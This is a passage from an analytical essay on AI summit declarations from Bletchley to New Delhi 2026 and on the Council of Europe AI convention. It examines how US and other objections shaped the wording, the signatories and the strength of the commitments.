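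China could accept the report because agreeing to it required little of it, so the commitment was uncontroversial or very nearly so. The report has also given governments a common account of the risks for more than two years. A promise that nobody opposes can still be useful if it gets people to do work they otherwise wouldn't have done.

The safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The network that the leaders had hoped for in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Kenya was a member, although it had not signed the leaders' declaration. Members have since tested models together.

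Their names have changed with the politics. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the three names now includes the word "safety". The British and American bodies still evaluate frontier models, though with more emphasis on national security, so their work has changed less than the new names suggest.

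### Whether governments would have acted anyway

A sceptic can object that the summits took credit for things already under way, which is largely true of the British institute. Emran Mian, the senior official who testified with Clifford, said that its predecessor, a government taskforce, had begun work about six months before the summit, with £100 million for its first years. Three leading AI companies had agreed over the summer to give the taskforce access to their models. METR dates the first company safety frameworks to September 2023, which was also before both summits.

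The case is weaker for the scientific report. Britain proposed it in the summit's preparatory papers, and no other government is known to have been planning one with both the United States and China. The summit also gave the writers a reason to finish quickly. Clifford thought a UN process would have taken longer.

The best evidence that the Seoul summit influenced the company frameworks is their timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit and would presumably have kept them without it. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline they had accepted nine months earlier. These six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days independently. The summit seems to have led them to put their frameworks in writing, though it probably did not make them any more cautious.

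Velasco and colleagues make the larger claim that the summits drove governments and companies to act and strengthened the position of safety teams inside companies. Those who had worked in such teams would know, but the memo contains no measurements. Bengio is also one of its authors, and it lists his report among the successes.

California has since given some of these safety frameworks legal weight. Its law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of fines gives a company that wrote a vague framework for Seoul another reason to keep it vague.

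## Paris 2025: the United States and Britain refuse to sign

Paris was the first AI summit at which governments publicly refused to sign the declaration. On 11 February 2025, the United States and Britain, which had endorsed all the earlier texts, declined to endorse the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. France, which chaired the summit with India, issued it without them. The Americans reportedly disliked wording that France kept, while Britain said the text was too weak.

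### What the statement asks of its signatories

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the official English text, which has six paragraphs. It sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
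- international cooperation on governance

The declaration lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some press reports and *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, give 61. The signatories include China, India, Japan and Canada.

The verbs in the Paris statement are weaker than even those in the Bletchley Declaration, and the signatories do not "resolve" to do anything. They "recognize the need" to learn more about AI and jobs, and they note that they discussed energy. In the only sentence that begins "We will", they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They also reaffirm their commitment, made in a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact, to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

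The most concrete item is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, models and computing power. A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists its nine founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other 49 states on the list made no commitment to it. So by the definition used here, nearly everything in the statement is an uncontroversial commitment for the governments that signed it.

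The declaration has one paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they name is to information integrity. They do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, which governments had named in 2023 and 2024, or the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to propose.

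### What Washington objected to

The American government gave no official explanation for not signing, according to Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit*. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that growth should come before safety. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times, lists his four principles: American AI should remain the world's gold standard, governments should not regulate the sector excessively, AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a censorship tool.

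Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection regulation, the GDPR. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. Neither point explains very well why the United States could not sign the statement, which does not extend either law or contain the word "regulation". Vance also agreed with the signatories on some subjects. He did not want AI to be "dominated by massive players", and they wanted to avoid market concentration.

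Anonymous accounts are more specific about the wording. The Times reported that the United States had pushed to remove the language on "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites another Times report, from the day before the refusals, that Washington had ruled out any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which reproduces a Financial Times article, cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and blamed the declaration's language about multilateralism. These accounts are compatible and can be compared with the declaration's text.

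| Reported American objection | Leaked draft, 30 January | Final text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Environmental impact | A priority, with a passage on energy | Same wording |
| The United Nations | Cites UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact | Same wording |
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | In the title and the text | Same wording |
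| Multilateralism | Cooperation on governance is a priority | Same wording |

France did not give way on four of the five, and by 30 January it had nothing left to concede on the fifth, existential risk.

### What changed between the drafts

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, printed the 30 January draft in full in its article *Leaked*. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a version from 7 February. The safety paragraph is the same in both versions and in the final text.

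Only one substantive sentence changed between drafts. In the 30 January draft, the signatories took note of discussions in other international forums. In the 7 February draft, they instead claimed to "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final text restored the earlier sentence. The mapping was probably the work of a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, which met for seven months before the summit. Singh and Verdier, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, presented its work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Perhaps some government did not want to endorse the mapping, so the co-chairs presented it under their own names instead. The change looks like a very small dilution. Nobody has said who asked for it, but if the United States did, it still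 did not sign.

France had time to offer changes to the declaration. The EU's member states had discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Council of the European Union had what it called the final version on 4 February, a week before the refusals. By the eve of the closing session, the press was reporting that neither Britain nor the United States would sign the text as it stood, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*. None of the press accounts describes a French offer to change it. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* reported from the venue that President Emmanuel Macron's team was instead playing down the declaration's importance.

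The hosts could have met some of the American objections by deleting the word "inclusive", which appears four times after the title, without releasing any government from a duty. But inclusion was the point of the text for them, as they had invited more than 100 countries to talk about access to AI. They may also have doubted that any deletion would persuade Vance to sign.

It is harder to establish whether safety language was cut before 30 January. The draft of 14 January predates Donald Trump's administration, which took office on 20 January, but neither that draft nor the next one is public. International Intrigue describes the early drafts as focused on safety as well as inclusion and sustainability. If that refers to versions older than the leaked one, the drafters did cut some safety language, possibly because the United States demanded it.

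The French hosts' views explain the declaration's omission of existential risk at least as well as pressure from Washington does. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and saw "no evidence" for them. Trust in AI and global governance were two of the five topics on the summit's programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participants had to hold presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, away from the summit.

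### Why Britain said no

The British government said it "agreed with much of" the declaration but did not sign because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government source quoted in The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025) said the declaration wasn't strong enough on security.

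If that was the real reason, Britain refused the text because it asked for too little, much as the European Union did at Antalya. The argument has some merit, because the statement omits the security risks that Britain had spent 2023 persuading others to acknowledge. But the Bletchley Declaration was no clearer about global governance. A footnote also limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so part of national security was always outside its scope. There is also no public sign that Britain proposed stronger wording. France could have copied a sentence on frontier risk from the Bletchley text, which both governments had already signed.

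Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the statement. Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the British government who found the wording "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite complaint.

Many people suspected that London was following Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" declining to sign if the Americans did. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports that London saw little sense in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP worried that American companies might stop giving the AI Safety Institute access to their latest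 models.

Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* also quotes Downing Street as saying that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, since The Times had reported them the day before. Still, Britain was not deferring to Washington on everything. In the same week the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones, and would not soften its online safety rules.

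Experts quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* saw Britain's refusal as reflecting both strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. That seems the most plausible account, since the declaration offered Britain too little to justify a disagreement with Washington, and its weakness on security gave ministers a respectable reason not to sign.

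The two refusals also show a limit of the reasoning behind Underdal's law, which applies only when negotiators can rank proposals on one scale. France could have met the American objections by cutting passages and the British one by adding some. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a process confined to the security risks of the most advanced models would have a better chance of American support, because it would not require regulation across the whole of society. A Paris text with less on inclusion and more on security might have suited both countries, but it would have offered much less to the African and Asian governments that came to discuss access to AI.

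### Empty for the critics, useful for the hosts

The United States objected to what the statement included, while safety campaigners thought it had no substance. Bradley found "effectively nothing except for platitudes" in the draft. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, urged countries not to sign. Some critics cared more about present harms. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute complains that the statement has "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable".

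The hosts wanted governments to treat AI as a public good, share it with poorer countries and look at its effects on work and energy, which no earlier summit had discussed in this way. Macron argued that rules were needed because people would reject AI if they could not trust it. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly that the summit's new institutions and money were "far more important than the communique". eTrade for all praised the declaration itself for its explicit call to avoid market concentration and its rare use of "must" in the principle that countries own their transition strategies.

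The critics are right about frontier risk, since the signatories said less than many of them had already said at Bletchley. The declaration is easier to defend on the hosts' own subjects, though the case for it is still not strong. Nicolas Moës, of the think tank The Future Society, considered the planned observatory on AI's energy use an important step, but an observatory only collects information.

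The Paris statement does not fit well with the claim that objections empty these texts. It contains empty commitments, as the claim predicts, but they cannot be concessions that won an American signature, because France did not meet the known American demands and the United States did not sign. The wording that the United States disliked stayed in, though it imposed almost no obligations.

A defender of the claim could reply that 58 other states also had to agree, and this may well be part of the explanation. CSIS thinks that inviting so many countries made consensus much harder, and the European Commission revised the text to reflect comments from EU governments. The final text supports open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks", a qualifier that looks like something a cautious state would ask for. But no objection from any of them is known, and the qualifier was already in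 the draft of 30 January.

### What the refusals cost, and who joined the side agreements

Britain did join the Coalition for Sustainable AI in Paris, which also includes leading companies, and backed a statement on cybersecurity. Joining the coalition is some evidence that Britain was not merely avoiding what Washington disliked, because "sustainable" was one of the words the Americans had wanted removed. Separate texts let a government support the parts it wanted without endorsing the whole, much as the three texts in Seoul had.

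Little that came out of the statement needed American participation. The public interest platform had nine founders and went ahead without the United States or Britain. It shares data and tools, so how much frontier development a country does hardly matters to it. The International Energy Agency, to which both countries already belonged, was to lead the energy observatory, although a good account of AI's energy use will need figures from American companies. France could therefore accept the American refusal without giving up what it had planned. Risk thresholds for frontier models would have needed American participation, because they would have applied largely to American companies.

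The refusals mostly hurt France's prestige. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, called them "a slap in the face for French diplomacy" in an interview with Coffey for *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*. She said the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind a text on human rights. France got China's signature but not those of the United States and Britain, two of its closest allies. It also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, which did not depend on the declaration.

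Britain risked part of the reputation it had built at Bletchley. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that refusing would undercut the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The trade body UKAI was pleased because it hoped to keep working closely with American partners. Any harm to the United States is difficult to find. It gave up a say over a text that would not have bound its companies, and it signed the next summit's declaration in New Delhi a year later.

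The refusals may have encouraged other countries not to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several more countries from the Bletchley process had refused by the end of the day. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are on the Bletchley list but not the Paris one, though none is known to have given a reason. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because these had produced so few tangible results, and governments could then concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

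## New Delhi 2026: a declaration that the United States and China both signed

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, endorsed this one, as did Britain, China, Russia and all 27 members of the European Union. New Delhi is therefore the central test of the claim that AI declarations lose their substance because of objectors. The drafters probably changed some wording to suit the United States, but that wording created no duties, and India's plans give little sign that it ever wanted any.

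### Seven parts and no duties

The Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces the final text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The text has seven parts between its preamble and conclusion, one for each of the themes that India called "chakras".

| Part | What the signatories say | What they do about the named initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI is important | "Take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
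| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI could drive development | "Take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses of AI |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry and suitable policies are important | "Recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Better research infrastructure can help scientists to use AI | "Take note of" the International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
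| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can help people to get information, services and opportunities | "Take note of the development of" a platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human Capital | People need skills to benefit from AI | "Take note of" principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | It is important to develop energy-efficient AI | "Recognize that" a set of voluntary principles would guide them, and "take note of" a playbook |

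The signatories "take note of" and "recognize" things six times each, but never "agree" or "resolve" to do anything. They say "we will" only once, in the preamble, where they promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". The declaration sets no deadline, specifies no sum of money and requests no progress report.

The signatories come closest to accepting a duty in the part on resilience, where they recognise that the voluntary principles "would guide us towards" efficient AI systems. A government accused of ignoring the principles could reply that they were voluntary. In the conclusion, the signatories "remain committed" to advancing their "shared aspirations", which are too general for anyone to check. Every passage therefore fits the definition of an uncontroversial commitment. The ministers in Seoul had at least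 named a product and a date, though they never delivered the product.

"Voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times, in a text of fewer than 1,000 words. Several of these uses are redundant. For example, the signatories call the Trusted AI Commons "voluntary and non-binding" and then refer to "its voluntary guidance note", although nobody has to follow a guidance note. At least one government seems to have wanted to rule out any suggestion of an obligation, but it is not known which.

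The declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "frontier". CEPA, an American foreign policy institute, also noted the absence of "risk" and "safety", and contrasted it with the repeated use of both at Bletchley. The signatories refer instead to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and to "potential security aspects" that they do not describe. The only potential harm from AI that they name is its growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

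*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. More than half of the decline had happened by Paris, in a text that the United States did not sign, so American pressure might explain why the last six references disappeared, but it explains the whole trend poorly.

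### The wording was settled before the summit

India published the declaration on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, but two papers circulated in Brussels show that governments were not still arguing about the text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, six days before the summit opened, contains a version marked "revised". It is almost word for word the final text, and the later changes, such as correcting "complimentarily" to "complementarity", did not affect the substance. A second Council paper repeated that version on 13 February, mistakes included.

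India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters on the Friday that he had more than 70 signatures and was "just trying to maximise the number", according to The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to ‘maximise’ signatories*. He would not describe the declaration's contents. TIME could report little about them beyond one phrase from an EU press release, although EU governments had already had the wording for ten days.

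Any weakening must therefore have come before 10 February. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the European Commission announced on 15 January that it meant to join talks on a declaration. A working party was due to consider this a week later. The EU probably took part in the bargaining between then and 10 February. The label "revised" implies at least one earlier draft, but none appears to be public.

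India's own announcements are the next best evidence, because they show what it called the themes before and during the negotiations.

| Date | Document | Theme on inclusion | Theme on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Government announcement | "Inclusion" | "Safe & Trusted AI" |
| 8 December 2025 | Government press release | "Inclusion" | "Safe & Trusted AI" |
| 8 February 2026 | Official statement | "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" | "Safe and Trusted AI" |
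| 10 February 2026 | Revised draft of the declaration | "Access for Social Empowerment" | "Secure and Trusted AI" |

The September names come from Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025), and the December names come from the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. India Tribune's *‘India-AI Impact Summit’ to focus on 7 Chakras* (2026) reported the February statement.

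The drafters replaced only one word in each heading, so the changes look deliberate. The two-day gap doesn't show when they were made, though. The statement of 8 February describes the summit's working groups, and the group on safety was still called "Safe and Trusted AI" after the declaration had replaced a word in that phrase. Officials may have changed the headings in the draft weeks earlier without renaming the groups.

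### From "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons"

DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on public policy, reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". It gives two examples. The declaration doesn't include the word "inclusivity", although inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit. And the "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations.

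DGA Group does not say who applied the pressure, and the word "appear" suggests that its staff partly inferred it. They were well placed to hear about the negotiations. According to LatestLY, the firm held an event on frontier AI safety in New Delhi that week with AI Safety Connect, a group that runs such meetings. The firm may also have been quicker than most to notice missing safety language.

Singh and colleagues confirm part of this account. They write that the Safe and Trusted AI working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing AI systems in developing countries. They do not mention outside pressure. In their view, India remained committed to discussing AI safety but did not push to include the subject in the declaration. If so, India may have lost very little by giving up the word.

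The drafters took "safety" out of the initiative's title, but it remained a safety project. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian research institute CPPR, describes the framework for the Trusted AI Commons as an open repository of technical AI safety resources. These include evaluation tools, benchmarks and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Why Washington is the likeliest source of the changes

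In the Paris declaration, France kept nearly all the wording that the Americans reportedly disliked. Comparing it with the New Delhi declaration shows how much of that wording remained a year later.

| Subject of the reported objection | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" AI | In the title and the text | Absent; the signatories refer to "access" |
| "Sustainable" AI | In the title and the text | Absent; they refer to "energy efficient" AI |
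| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Environmental impact | A priority, with a passage on energy | A sentence on AI's use of energy and natural resources |
| The United Nations | Its resolutions and the Global Digital Compact | Not named; "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Multilateralism | Cooperation on governance is a priority | "International cooperation", but no mention of "governance" |

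The New Delhi text is closer to the American position on every subject except existential risk, which France had already left out. That is unlikely to be a coincidence. The table cannot show whether the Americans asked for these changes or India made them in advance because it knew why they had refused the previous text. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so it would have heard the objections firsthand.

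In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the American delegation confirmed that the US government still disliked the ideas missing from the declaration. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralisation. He argued that focusing on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He spoke on 20 February, after the wording was final, so the speech shows his government's views but not what it had asked for.

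The three pieces of evidence for dilution are therefore nearly all present. The American objection is known from Paris, and the United States signed in New Delhi. We can see the matching change only by comparing India's public plans with its draft, which is weaker evidence than two successive drafts would be. It still seems more likely than not that the drafters gave up "inclusion" and "safe" to get the American signature. India does not seem to have lost interest in either word, since Modi spoke about inclusivity at the summit and Vaishnaw said, on the day India published the declaration, that "safety and trust are at the centre".

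Other participants may have pushed for some of the changes. Britain had wanted more on security in Paris, so it may have welcomed the change from "safe" to "secure". According to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support for some of the initiatives because it thought they duplicated the work of UN bodies. An objection like that could explain why the signatories only "take note of" most of them.

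India could have kept "inclusive" and published the text without Washington's signature, as France had done. None of the other signatories is known to have defended the missing words, and France itself signed the declaration without them.

### Signing a declaration and rejecting global governance

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the summit. The declaration India published the next day listed the United States as a signatory. His statement and the declaration conflict less than they seem to, because the declaration does not contain the word "governance". It refers to national sovereignty, national laws and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Kratsios himself said that people would trust AI only if policies safeguarded the public interest.

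He also advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The New Delhi Declaration does not sacrifice any country's self-determination, so by his classification it seems to be symbolic.

The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) came out on the same day as the speech. It says that by endorsing the declaration the EU would reaffirm its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The EU and the United States could sign the same declaration while pursuing opposite aims because it does not settle whether global governance is desirable.

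The United States and India also issued a joint statement on 20 February, which shows what Washington would sign when it needed only India's agreement. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the two governments promised to "pursue a global approach to AI that is unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Kerala Kaumudi adds that they wanted to move beyond "the paralysis of fear". NDTV lists the statement's three pillars as regulation that favours innovation, the physical infrastructure for AI, and free enterprise across borders.

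None of this language is in the multilateral declaration. The Americans apparently either did not ask the other governments to call caution "paralysis" or failed to persuade them. The declaration is compatible with American policy, but it is milder than what Washington wanted to say and what European governments had said in Paris.

The bilateral statement also weakens the idea that Washington forced its views on a reluctant host, since India agreed to a text much closer to American views than the declaration was. India had other business with Washington as well. In his speech, Kratsios recalled that President Donald Trump had repealed export rules that put India in a "second tier", and he announced financing and technical help for developing countries that buy American AI. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains, that day. The declaration could therefore have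 been part of a wider bargain, but there is no direct evidence that anyone offered anything in return for a signature or particular wording.

Britain's signature makes its refusal to sign in Paris a year earlier look stranger. It had found the Paris statement unclear on governance and weak on security, yet the New Delhi text does not mention governance and deals with security in two vague sentences. The reversal fits best with the suspicion that Britain had followed the United States in Paris, though its standards may have changed, or it may have decided that a declaration with almost everyone's support was worth having.

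China seems to have asked for little. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, reports that China's delegation, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements. The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. Reports beforehand suggested that China planned to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. Chen called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance, which the declaration leaves out.

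Of the major powers, the United States wanted the least global governance, and the declaration is at or near the level it wanted, as Underdal's law predicts. But the law applies when other governments want more and cannot get it, and it is doubtful that India, the host, wanted more.

### What India had wanted from the start

India's published plans support the rival explanation that it wanted a mild text on development. A concept paper from IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, set the aim of moving the global agenda "from aspiration to impact". A January 2026 paper from the Press Information Bureau emphasised "measurable social and economic outcomes". In the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*, the transcript of a pre-summit discussion, a speaker on the Indian side said that the earlier summits had done important work on safety, but India wanted to shift the conversation "from commitments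 to outcomes".

This suggests that India was not planning to ask governments for strict commitments. Indian experts outside the government also expected voluntary arrangements. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) described India's approach as focused on inclusion and argued for "accountable voluntary mechanisms". The seven themes the government announced in September 2025 closely match the seven parts of the final text. No document shows another government removing an Indian proposal for frontier model rules, a deadline or a joint testing programme.

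The rival explanation accounts less well for the dropping of "inclusion" and "safe". Both were part of India's own plan, and the Press Information Bureau had said in December that the themes covered AI safety and accountability frameworks. Inclusion was a large part of India's development agenda, so a government pursuing that agenda had no obvious reason to drop the word.

American preferences therefore seem the most likely reason for the missing words, and India's plans the most likely reason for the lack of duties. If Washington had stayed away, the declaration would probably have called for safe and inclusive AI but still imposed no duties on anyone.

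The original claim could still hold if India left out stronger commitments from the start because it expected an American refusal. The drafts could not disprove this. But India named one of its themes "Inclusion" seven months after the Americans had refused a text with "inclusive" in its title. A government trying to anticipate their objections would probably have chosen another word. India also had its own reasons to avoid strict rules, since it wanted investment. Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and the AI investment announced alongside it exceeded $200 billion.

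### How many governments signed

The Embassy of India in Belgrade published a copy of the declaration that lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The first total was 88, and the later one was 91.

Singh and colleagues give the April figure as 92 countries plus the two organisations in one essay, and as "over ninety-two countries and international organizations" in another. In the first, they may have mistaken a total for the number of countries. Most of the other differences arise because governments kept joining and some writers counted organisations as countries.

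Of the six governments that signed at Bletchley but not in Paris, five signed in New Delhi: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. Turkey, the sixth, is not on the embassy's list. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, noted that the United States had signed alongside Iran and Russia, neither of which had endorsed the Bletchley text. Every country that attended the Bletchley summit endorsed its declaration, but more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi and not all of them signed.

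### Whether wide support is worth having

India saw the length of the list as an achievement in itself. Vaishnaw said that the world had accepted Modi's "human-centric AI vision", according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. Singh and colleagues argue more cautiously that the summit proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation. They also argue that it established access to AI and its benefits for development as subjects in their own right, which governments could take up before they had dealt with safety. On this view, later hosts will struggle to return to an agenda written mainly by the countries that build frontier models.

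Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. She told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) are concerned about the terms on which developing countries take part. They refer to a trend in which these countries offer their resources, their land and access to their populations to help AI expand.

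Kak is right about the promises, but a US signature is a poor measure of how demanding a text is. The Paris statement also committed its signatories to almost nothing, and the United States refused to sign it. Mainly the vocabulary changed between the two summits. The US government seems to object to endorsing certain ideas even where they create no obligations, so its signature shows only that the text leaves those ideas out.

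Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more favourable, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today. He thought it most important that there were any at all, and wanted governments to build on them by negotiating binding rules to protect people from unacceptable risks. Climate negotiators built on the weakened Glasgow sentence about coal, but that sentence at least identified what governments should reduce. The New Delhi signatories named no unacceptable risk, so negotiators would do better to build on the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

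The case for breadth also depends on what the signatories are supposed to do together. In the simple formula of level multiplied by coverage, full coverage adds nothing if the level is zero. Breadth is more useful for a library of tools, which improves as more countries contribute and does not require the largest developers to limit themselves. The declaration is easier to defend as an introduction to such projects than as an agreement about AI's risks.

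### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Singh and colleagues, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected.

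These promises are more specific than anything the governments signed, and outsiders can check whether a company has published data. They were also easy for some companies to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research in 2025 on how people used their products, so the first promise largely described what they already did. The second could require more work, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers have hardly tested.

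IAPS considers the commitments a retreat from the safety promises companies made in Seoul, though it notes that several companies had not kept those. A modest promise that companies keep could achieve more than an ambitious one they ignore, but the New Delhi promises do not cover the same dangers as the Seoul ones. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, expects companies to report their progress through existing systems such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which developers all answer the same questions about their practices.

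### What became of the initiatives

The governments' initiatives have advanced at different speeds. India launched the Global AI Impact Commons at the summit, with examples of AI in farming, health care, education and public administration. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI had 25 endorsers by the end of April, according to Singh and colleagues. More than three times as many governments and organisations had signed the declaration, which took note of the charter.

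The Trusted AI Commons had not opened to the public when DGA Group wrote its account in late February. The firm found no other concrete progress in New Delhi on the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that earlier summits had discussed. Two months later, Singh and colleagues still called putting the summit's platforms into operation "the challenge ahead". They also asked whether the Impact Commons would help countries learn from one another or join the many well-intentioned international projects that hardly anyone uses.

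## The Council of Europe AI convention: an objection traced through the drafts

The only public drafts of the New Delhi declaration are late, so the argument that its drafters weakened it relies partly on India's earlier announcements. The Council of Europe's AI convention is better documented because the organisation published drafts during the negotiations. Between the first and last drafts, a rule covering private companies became a choice for each government. The United States had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, and it signed the weaker version.

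### A treaty written with non-members

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it are legally bound to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

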